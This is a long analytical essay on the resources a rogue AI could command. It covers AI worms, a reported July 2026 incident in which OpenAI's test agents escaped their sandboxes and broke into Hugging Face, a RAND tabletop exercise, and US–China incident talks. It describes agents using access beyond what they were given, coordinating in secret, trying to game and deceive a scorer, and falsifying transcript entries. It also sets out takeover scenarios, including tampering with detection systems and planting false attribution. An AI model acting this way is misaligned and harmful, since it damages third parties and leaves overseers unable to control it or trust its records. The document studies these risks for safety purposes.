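To estimate the effect of AI, they modelled how many groups could make such a worm, how willing those groups would be to release it, and how much damage it would do. With the Forecasting Research Institute, they also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Respondents compared a world without further AI progress to one in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The default assumption in the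 second scenario was that anyone could download the AI models and that the models had no safeguards.

By the model's estimates, the AI in the second scenario would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. When the respondents estimated the risk directly, their median probability of at least one $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total expected damage that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

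Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and Halstead and Righetti present the results as orders of magnitude. The respondents had read an early version of the report before they answered, so their broad agreement with it is weaker support than if they had reached the same figures independently.

The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both forecasts predate Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was much better at developing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now think the forecasts look conservative. The two researchers don't consider the threshold met, because at the time of writing nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. That is reasonable for a study of human hackers, but a rogue AI would not have to wait for a public release. Safeguards that make a model refuse a hacker's request may also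 do little to stop a model that is pursuing its own aims.

All of these are estimates of what owners would lose, not of what an attacker would gain.

### What an AI could do with hijacked machines

A criminal gang makes money from a hijacked machine by sending spam, stealing passwords or renting it to others, so it needs customers and a safe way to collect payment. An AI could use the machine's computing power directly by running copies of itself. In 2009, some analysts wondered whether Conficker's creators planned to sell computing time on infected machines. The Rendon Group thought this unlikely, but computing might be the most obvious use of such machines for an AI.

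An AI could also pay more attention to each machine. Ten people who controlled five million computers would have 500,000 each to manage, and could do little more than send them all the same instructions. Copies of an AI might read the files on every machine, notice that one belonged to an engineer at a power company, and treat it differently.

They might not need to wait for orders either. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a prototype worm, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), that spread across a test network without human intervention (The Star, *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI*, 2026). The researchers kept it in an isolated virtual environment. According to Scientific American, earlier worms could only follow their designers' instructions, whereas one that uses AI can learn. Blocking a list of website names would probably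 do much less to stop a worm that could decide for itself what to do next.

But most computers are poorly suited to running a powerful AI. The very large model in Hjalmar Wijk's estimate takes up 10 terabytes and needs about 160 H100 chips. A PC with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold 1/625 of it. If Maersk's 45,000 PCs each had that much memory, together they could hold 72 copies, but the parts of each copy would have to work together over a network.

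Ordinary internet connections are too slow to do this well. Suppose 625 home computers in different cities each held one part of the model and passed their results along a chain, with a delay of 20 milliseconds at each step. The model would take at least 12.5 seconds to produce one token, whereas each agent in the earlier calculation used 50 tokens a second. The chain could serve many agents at once, but all would be very slow. It would also break whenever somebody switched off a computer, unless the AI had a spare ready. Sending the model to a new site would take more than nine days at 100 megabits per second. A 10-gigabyte model would arrive in under 15 minutes and could run on one good PC, but it would be much less capable.

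The machines most useful to an AI would therefore be those in data centres. A cluster of 160 H100s in one building would probably be more useful to it than all of Maersk's PCs. But a company that has paid millions of dollars for such chips, or rents them out by the hour, has good reason to watch for unauthorised use.

Conficker was hard to notice partly because it used so little of each machine's processing power and bandwidth. An AI running on the same machine would need a lot of both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner discovers an AI after 5 days if it uses the whole machine, but after 100 days if it uses a tenth. The AI would get twice as much work out of the machine by using a tenth, but this would take 100 days. In a contest that lasted a week, it would get less than one day of the whole machine's work that way.

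The computers still infected with Conficker after six years were mostly ones that nobody had bothered to check, and many were old. People are likely to check the machines an AI would most want much sooner, so Conficker's long survival is weak evidence that an AI could keep control of those machines for years.

These limits matter much less to an AI that only wants to disable computers. NotPetya did not need powerful chips or fast connections at Maersk, and it did not need to stay hidden after doing its damage. An AI that copied NotPetya could do great harm to people without gaining any usable machines. But it would also reveal that an attack was under way, and if it still depended on rented servers and human suppliers, it might destroy systems it needed.

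## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to or knew they were doing it. Human programmers wrote NotPetya and Conficker, but here the agents chose the target, found the way in and divided the work themselves.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each task gives an agent a program with one flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. Agents given such a task often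 looked for a way to cheat.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the fullest outside account of the intrusion. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

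### Whose resources the agents used

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet connection. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package server. Some agents worked out how to leave messages for one another on that server, and some found a way through it to the internet. They then collected what they needed from a series of other owners.

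| Resource | Who owned or rented it | How the agents came to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and running time | OpenAI | OpenAI assigned them to the test |
| Package server | OpenAI | OpenAI gave the agents access, and some then broke its security |
| Account on a file-storage service | One of the service's users | The login had leaked onto the internet |
| Cloud machine | A customer of the company Modal | Agents broke into an application that required no login |
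| 14 Hugging Face logins | Hugging Face's users | The logins were sitting in a public dataset |
| 41 production workers | Hugging Face | Agents broke in |

(A worker here is one of many identical programs that process datasets on Hugging Face's servers.)

A comparison of human and AI holdings on 11 July would have put every line of this table on the human side, because the agents owned nothing. They used only what they had hijacked or what the company testing them had lent them.

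The chips are the hardest item to classify. If hardware counts as people's until they can no longer switch it off, OpenAI's chips stayed on the human side even while agents used them to attack another company. OpenAI could have ended the runs at any moment but did not know it had a reason to. The rule therefore overstates human power, because an owner who is unaware of the misuse gets no benefit from being able to stop it, and the AI has the use of the machine in the meantime.

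The 41 workers added little or nothing to the agents' computing power, since the agents kept running on OpenAI's hardware. The workers were valuable because they stored passwords and keys that gave access to other systems. Within 13 hours of first running code on one worker, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and staff messaging.

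The agents got much further with 41 workers than Conficker's controllers did with millions of machines, because the workers held keys to other systems and the agents had enough copies to examine what they found. Ranking the two cases by the number of hijacked machines would have put them in the wrong order.

Much of this also took the agents very little effort. They found the 14 logins in one public dataset and the storage account's login in a public archive of pasted text. People had already left some of their resources open to anyone before any break-in.

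### How the agents worked together

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that week and did not intend them to communicate. On the evening of 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible used a folder name on the package server to ask for help. It had noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents could see their names. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in this way. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

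The agents soon divided the work. About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the founder joined with a much larger running-time budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it took over as a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and many recipients passed part of their work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. During the attack on Hugging Face, other agents took over as coordinators and assigned their peers to separate "lanes".

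Some agents accepted work that reduced their own chances of success. The coordinators wanted to know what would happen if an agent disabled the program it was supposed to attack, which would almost certainly make that agent fail. Recruiters looked for agents with little running time left and urged them to volunteer, sometimes with considerable pressure. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

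The agents also needed ways to settle conflicts over shared files and tools. They gave some of these an "owner", and an agent could post a "hold" to make others wait or a "veto" to stop a plan. Once, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not answer. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case and announced a countdown. When no veto came, it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

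These rules failed at other times. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its hold. On 13 July an agent mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, signing 429 in all, though one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

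Refusals were rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out. Another kept using its stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could use the hijacked Modal machine to email a researcher and request a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, including one that gave its reasons for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it."

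Coordination was partial mainly because most agents never took part. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of the agents used the board and no more than 3.5 per cent attacked Hugging Face. Many of the others had tasks they could solve, or never saw the messages. Nearly all the agents that were on the board at the right time cooperated.

Tom Davidson has suggested that one AI in a plot might report the others. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Some thought reporting was not their job, and some saw no way to do it. The result is discouraging, but nearly all these agents were copies of one model, and nobody had offered them a reward for reporting or given them an obvious address to write to. Agents from rival developers might behave differently.

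Wijk and colleagues think the agents, working as a group, reached some results that a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-lived one, probably could not have. But they find it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. For example, the agents spent much effort predicting when their sandboxes would restart, and several confident forecasts were wrong.

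The attack stemmed from a mistake the agents shared. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would examine their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so they did not rely on this method. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Hundreds of agents acted together for days on the same false belief and none appears to have corrected it, a weakness one would expect in a force made up largely of identical copies.

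The attack then lost most of its strength before anyone deliberately stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. If so, the agents lost their coordinators because they were running on hardware that somebody else managed.

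### What OpenAI and Hugging Face each knew

OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. During training in May, agents left notes for one another on the package server. An internal team saw some of this and noticed that an agent had reached the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

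Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked out the package server. While restoring it on 5 July, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, closed the route the agents had used and started a clean replacement on 6 July. The cyber tests resumed the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that at that point the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see its significance. Agents reached the internet through the replacement server about 47 hours after it started.

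The break-in at Hugging Face began on Saturday 11 July. The company's security system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected it. On 13 July the company cut off the agents' access and asked Modal to close the hijacked cloud machine. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their logins had stopped working, and one of them took the error to mean that the server was busy and decided to wait. On 16 July Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company could not name the model or its operator.

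On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI had not yet recognised its own part in the attack. Two days later its monitoring tool raised another alert, this time about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs.

Staff reviewing the agents' stored files on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out this exchange as his favourite detail. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

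| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June to the first steps to stop the runs on 19 July | 22 days |
| Agents' first command on a Hugging Face worker to the last action that Hugging Face recovered | 46 hours |
| Hugging Face's public disclosure to the discovery of the link | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July to the first steps to stop the runs | 5½ hours |

Each company had information that the other needed. OpenAI could have stopped the agents, and it held transcripts in which they discussed Hugging Face at length, but it did not know about the attack because nobody there was looking for one on an outside company. Hugging Face knew about the attack and had a record of what the attacker did and which credentials it took. It could not see who was running the agents, so it could only shut them out of its own systems, and they might then have gone on to another target.

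Knowledge enters the formula for usable resources through the share that a side can direct, because a side cannot direct resources at a contest it has not noticed. OpenAI's share was effectively zero for most of the period and then rose very quickly. Once staff understood the problem, they could end the runs without any other company's consent.

Coordination between the companies was easy by most standards, since both were willing to help and only a few other firms had to act. It still took four days to connect the published attack with the system behind it. Outsiders were still waiting for details on 29 July, when Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had published a 23-page technical account while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its statement, and that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI for more. Governments trying to attribute an attack during a national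 crisis would have to coordinate many more parties.

### Why the strongest commercial models could not help

Hugging Face needed AI to understand the attack because it involved too many actions for people to review quickly. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later technical account, in which it reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or between two and three a minute.

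The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading models, using their developers' paid online services. This required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and code. The developers blocked these requests because their filters could not distinguish a security team studying an attack from a criminal planning one.

Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own hardware, where no outside company's filter applied. Hugging Face reports that using the model let it reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. GLM-5.2 also deciphered most of the instructions that the agents had encrypted. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including the credentials in it, on the company's own systems.

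The commercial models were a clear case of a nominal resource that could not be mobilised. Hugging Face could not use them on this problem, even though they had spare capacity for paying customers and their developers presumably had no wish to protect the attacker. The filters restricted only one side, because OpenAI had switched off the same kind of filter for the agents.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and at first its filters interfered with their work too. OpenAI then gave them a version without these filters. It also raised their speed limit tenfold over the three visits, and they used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing. So the owner of a restricted resource can release it within days if it knows who is asking and trusts them. Hugging Face had no such arrangement when it needed one.

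How much harm the blocking did is uncertain. Hugging Face does not say how long it spent on the failed attempts. It finished the analysis quickly with GLM-5.2, but it is an AI company with its own chips and staff who know how to run such models. A hospital or water company in the same position might have had no substitute.

Hugging Face advises others to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. It says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models and that it has shared its experience with the developers concerned. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, calling for broad access to AI for every defender, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Willison considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure software.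 OpenAI argued that models with strong hacking skills can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do.

Wider access also helps attackers. Criminals can obtain an open-weight model as easily as hospitals can, and attackers could easily deceive a filter that accepted anyone who claimed to be investigating an attack. Developers could instead approve organisations in advance and relax the filters for them. That would have helped Hugging Face if it had been approved, but approval tends to favour large and well-connected organisations.

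Defenders in a contest with a rogue AI would also have to decide whether to trust the model doing their analysis. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attacking agents, some of which ran on the same model. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to spell out that an agent had written a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. They saw no sign that the model was deliberately lying but could not rule it out. A model from a different developer, such as GLM-5.2, might be safer even if it were somewhat less capable.

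### Changes since the attack

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. The attack had run over a weekend, and the company has changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

OpenAI had more to change. It is cutting the connections between its research systems and the internet, and it requires risky tests to run behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should no longer be enough for an agent to escape. It is expanding its use of AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions as they work. It also plans to change how it trains models, because some agents earned rewards in training by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and this behaviour became more common as training went on.

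OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack in detail and using what it learned to improve its detection methods. An alert alone would also not have been enough. Staff received one on 27 June, correctly connected it with the test and the message board, and then let the run continue.

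A new rule may therefore matter more than the monitors. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building tools that can halt every test of a given kind at once, and a procedure that settles in advance who may order this. In the formula, these measures raise the share of its own systems that OpenAI can direct in the first hour. They don't help a company that, like Hugging Face, cannot reach the machines the agents are running on.

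Some of the protections already existed but were not in use during the tests. When OpenAI reran the tests with the instructions that models receive in its commercial products, their tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly, 700 attackers would become seven. So few might never have found one another among tens of thousands of agents, although a single agent posted the first message on the board.

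### How far the case applies to a rogue AI

For a few days the agents met the definition of a rogue AI, but they were only trying to pass a test. Of the first 100 agents examined from the hour when the most agents joined the attack, about 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The agents had no apparent plan to keep Hugging Face's machines or to keep running after the test.

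The intrusion could lead us to overestimate or underestimate what an escaped AI could do. The agents had advantages that an escaped AI would lack. OpenAI supplied their chips, removed their filters and launched so many of them that a few hundred could find one another. But they made little effort to avoid human attention. They worked hard to deceive the automatic scorer, and some developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as Wijk and colleagues could see. An AI that tried as hard to deceive its human overseers would probably have been harder to catch.

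OpenAI's ability to end the runs was decisive, but ending them did not immediately make its systems safe. The agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July included some that ran a different internal model. They found key material that the earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator control. That day agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring. OpenAI began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it had shut down what it believed were all runs of the research model's family, but it then found another little-used version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The shutdown took this long even though OpenAI had full authority over the hardware and no agents were known to be resisting. Copies scattered across rented machines in several countries would presumably take much longer to find.

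Wijk and colleagues list several other cautions about their findings. They believe they saw a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report before publication, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what the report discloses. They say they considered how their wording might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators, but they stand by their substantive claims. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit, so the account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI's own report.

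People who accept these facts still disagree about what they mean. OpenAI describes the behaviour as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also stresses that the models were working under reduced safeguards. Yet OpenAI's technical report warns companies that human attackers will soon use similar and more sophisticated groups of agents.

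Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators and the source of the estimates behind Holden Karnofsky's count of AI copies, is much more pessimistic, though she speaks only for herself. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, and was surprised that so many were working together and accepting losses for the group. In earlier cases of cheating, a single agent typically edited a test or looked up an answer. She thinks this incident, compared with those, feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within about six months the most capable agents will probably be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company.

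The later steps in Cotra's argument are more speculative. The hidden agents would tamper with the systems meant to find them and recruit newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to these models, until the agents controlled the company in practice. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same models. One reader objected that most means of seizing power by force would not be available within six months, although Cotra's six months refers only to the first step. Another suggested that "rogue" might be the wrong word for systems that were simply trying very hard to complete a task.

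"More than halfway" is Cotra's impression of how the agents behaved, not a measurement of their power. In terms of resources, they were nowhere near a takeover, since they had no chips, money or factories of their own and OpenAI was able to stop them. But the route she describes, which resembles one that Karnofsky described, does not require an AI to own any of these at first, because the company would keep supplying them. The July agents showed that part of this route is feasible by using OpenAI's hardware for their own project for days and falsifying a few records. To complete the route, later agents would have to hide their work for months or years from people who now know what to look for.

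## RAND's exercise on a global attack by rogue AI agents

Governments could not simply end the runs, as OpenAI did, if rogue agents had already spread to other people's machines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which American officials and analysts faced an attack by such agents. In the scenario, the players could call on the whole US government, but they struggled to choose a response until they knew who had attacked. Even then, they doubted that the government could switch off the machines involved.

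### Two turns, a week apart

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a security crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

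The first turn takes place in late 2025 or early 2026. A huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. The players have to advise the president although nobody knows who is responsible.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. The agents do not communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

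### Why the attacker's identity mattered so much

In all four runs, the players discussed who was most likely to be behind the attack, a problem security analysts call attribution. The response they favoured and the role they wanted China to play depended heavily on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to block Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
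| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

The players saw the most effective responses to China and to a rogue AI as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly send its fleet towards Taiwan to confront China while asking Chinese officials to help it close networks. The players could not hedge by doing half of each, because mobilising against China would discourage the cooperation they would need against an AI.

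Uncertainty about who is attacking can make the same resources prevent much less harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the right response prevents 10 units of harm compared with waiting, and the wrong one adds 10. A government that is certain of the attacker can expect to prevent 10 units, while one with the same ships, money and staff that is only 60 per cent sure can expect to prevent 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If wrongly blaming China would add 30 units of harm, because it could start a war with a country whose help was needed, mobilising against China is better than waiting only if officials are more than 75 per cent sure that China was the attacker.

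A rogue AI might exploit this by sending its attacks through Chinese servers or imitating the methods of known Chinese hackers, which would take very little computing power. If the deception worked, the two countries with the most advanced AI industries would spend the first days of the contest preparing to fight each other. It could also fail, since mistakes in the planted evidence could lead investigators back to whoever planted it.

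Identifying an AI as the attacker would not free all of America's forces either. The players wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis, so some forces would have to keep watching human rivals.

The players found some actions that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They would strengthen cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military assets such as command and communications systems. They would also isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles. These mainly defensive steps might slow a rogue AI, but they would not remove it from the machines it already held, and most would need the cooperation of private companies.

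### Machines that the government does not own

In every run, players wanted to shut down the systems that the attacker might have infected, but questioned whether the government could do it. Private companies own and operate most of these systems. Many of the robots may also be imported, so officials would have to deal with foreign manufacturers.

The players also did not know what to disconnect first. They did not know in detail which infrastructure was most at risk, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list covers much of the economy, including energy, water, finance and food, so it gives little help in choosing specific facilities to disconnect. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing there.

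Shutdown switches installed in advance might help, but they also raise problems. A machine under an attacker's control may ignore a software shutdown command, so some players thought the switch would have to be a physical part of the machine. In two runs, players discussed the security and civil-rights concerns of fitting such switches to large numbers of connected products. An attacker who gained control of a remote switch could also turn off machines that people needed.

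The government would also have to borrow expertise in AI from others. The players wanted to capture and study a copy of the rogue system, and in every run at least some of them thought that defending against such attacks would probably require AI too. Many noted that the people with the right skills work mostly for AI companies. Players in one run added that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telephone and data networks, which officials would need when asking for help.

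In two runs, the players discussed what to ask of the population, the largest resource that a country counts as its own. Some thought that the threat might justify something like civil defence, with citizens destroying dangerous machines themselves. Others objected that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The players did not reach a consensus in either run, but in both they agreed that the government would need a clear public message.

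### Agreement, authority and free riders

The exercise separates two requirements for coordination, and failing to meet either can delay a response. People have to agree on what the threat is, and somebody has to have the authority to act on it. In the second turn, the players knew they faced a rogue AI but still had no reliable way to shut down the machines it was using. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI had full authority over its agents but didn't know about their attack.

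The remedies also differ. A legislature can grant authority in advance, but agreement about who is attacking depends on evidence that may not exist until the attack. If officials need a week to identify the attacker and then two more to obtain legal authority, a law passed beforehand would eliminate only the last two weeks of delay.

Authority can still matter even when every company and government recognises the danger and wants to stop the AI. The economist Mancur Olson explained the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a benefit goes to all members of a group whether or not they helped to produce it, each member bears the full burden of its own contribution but receives only a fraction of the benefit. That fraction is usually smaller in a larger group, so large groups often fail to act on an interest that all their members share. They need compulsion, or rewards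 that go only to those who contribute.

Suppose that 100 equal firms each own data centres where a rogue AI may be hiding. Closing one firm's data centres for a week costs that firm $10 million and prevents $100 million of damage, spread evenly over all 100 firms. The firm's own share of the benefit is $1 million, so it stays open and hopes that others will close. If all the firms closed, each would lose $10 million but avoid $100 million of damage. If there were only five firms, each would receive $20 million of the benefit from its own closure, so it would have reason to close whatever the others did. A fine of $20 million a day for staying open would also give each of the 100 firms reason to close.

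Olson's problem is therefore likely to be worse for some resources than for others. A few companies own a large part of the world's AI chips, so their situation is closer to the case of five firms. Robots, pumps and industrial controls belong to many owners, each of whom could reasonably think that one more machine makes no difference. An owner whose factory is under attack has a private reason to act, but by then the AI may already control the machine.

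Copies of an AI may suffer less from this problem if they care about the same outcome and not about their own survival. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion gave up their own chances of success to get information for the group. Agents with different aims would be tempted, much as the firms are, to let others run the risks of attacking a well-defended target and being discovered. RAND's scenario leaves this out because its agents have already spread and begun to act by the time the players learn of them.

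### How far to trust the exercise

Many of the players thought that an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. This is weak evidence about the real odds, since RAND had written that spread into the scenario. RAND also told the players to assume that the world's vulnerabilities would be similar to those of 2025. The scenario did not require the agents to find chips or earn money, and it did not show how much useful work they could get out of the factories they entered.

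The players produced a long list of things the government lacked, partly because RAND wanted to know what capabilities and plans officials would wish for in such a crisis. An exercise designed to find America's strengths might have produced a more encouraging list from the same people.

Fifty people took part, and only 17 of them were current or former government officials. Eleven of those officials were in the last run, which had no outside analysts. The other three runs had six officials and 33 analysts in total. RAND found many of the players through their work on AI or on the recommendation of people already invited, so they may have taken the threat more seriously than a real committee would. A later report in the same series, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026), covered an AI-generated virus and drew on ten runs and 119 participants.

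All the players represented the same government. They agreed that they would need China's help against a rogue AI, but nobody played the Chinese leaders who would decide whether to give it. People also talk differently when a mistake has no consequences. Real officials might be more cautious than the players, or fear might make them settle disagreements that a two-hour discussion left open.

These criticisms apply less to the finding about attribution. That finding depends mainly on the United States regarding China as a rival, which is also true outside the exercise, and groups of players with very different compositions reached it.

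### When governments have acted within hours

Governments have sometimes overcome both obstacles quickly. On 11 September 2001, American air-traffic authorities ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land, and controllers guided about 4,500 to the ground in under three hours. Canada took in more than 200 diverted flights. Private companies owned most of the large aircraft, and the authorities gave the order before anyone had established who was behind the attacks.

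Grounding the aircraft was the right step whoever the hijackers were, so officials did not have to identify them first. Unlike RAND's players, they also had a single regulator that already had the power to close American airspace, and controllers who could see nearly all the aircraft on their screens and speak to the pilots by radio. No regulator can monitor the world's servers and robots that closely, or directly contact whoever is running them.

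Institutions from different governments can also act together. On 8 October 2008, during the financial crisis, six central banks, including those of the United States, the euro area and Britain, announced interest-rate cuts at the same time, and China's central bank also cut rates that day. Each bank had authority over its own rates, and their officials had known one another for years.

These successes were chosen with hindsight, and governments do not always coordinate well. In early 2020, they responded to Covid-19 at very different speeds and competed for masks. Still, the successes suggest that RAND's players were describing a lack of preparation more than a fixed limit on what governments can do. When someone already has the authority, the contacts and a list of what to switch off, the directable share of a resource can rise within an afternoon.

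### The US–China incident channel

The players thought that a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, would help the two governments understand the threat and coordinate a response. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the two countries had already held their first high-level talks on AI dangers near San Francisco in 2023. When the delegations met again in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as largely theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls. But that November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

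The talks then lapsed until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. He left chip export controls out of the proposal. Five days later, the White House announced that the countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which the two governments use different names for the dialogue. The US government calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI.

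The governments took almost three years to get from their first talks to an agreement, but only five days to get there from the formal proposal. Agreeing to have a channel is also much easier than deciding when to use it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggests an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country as a likely trigger, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. If an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion reached a Chinese company, Washington might report it under Triolo's trigger but not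 under Chan's.

According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in November that the channel should let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

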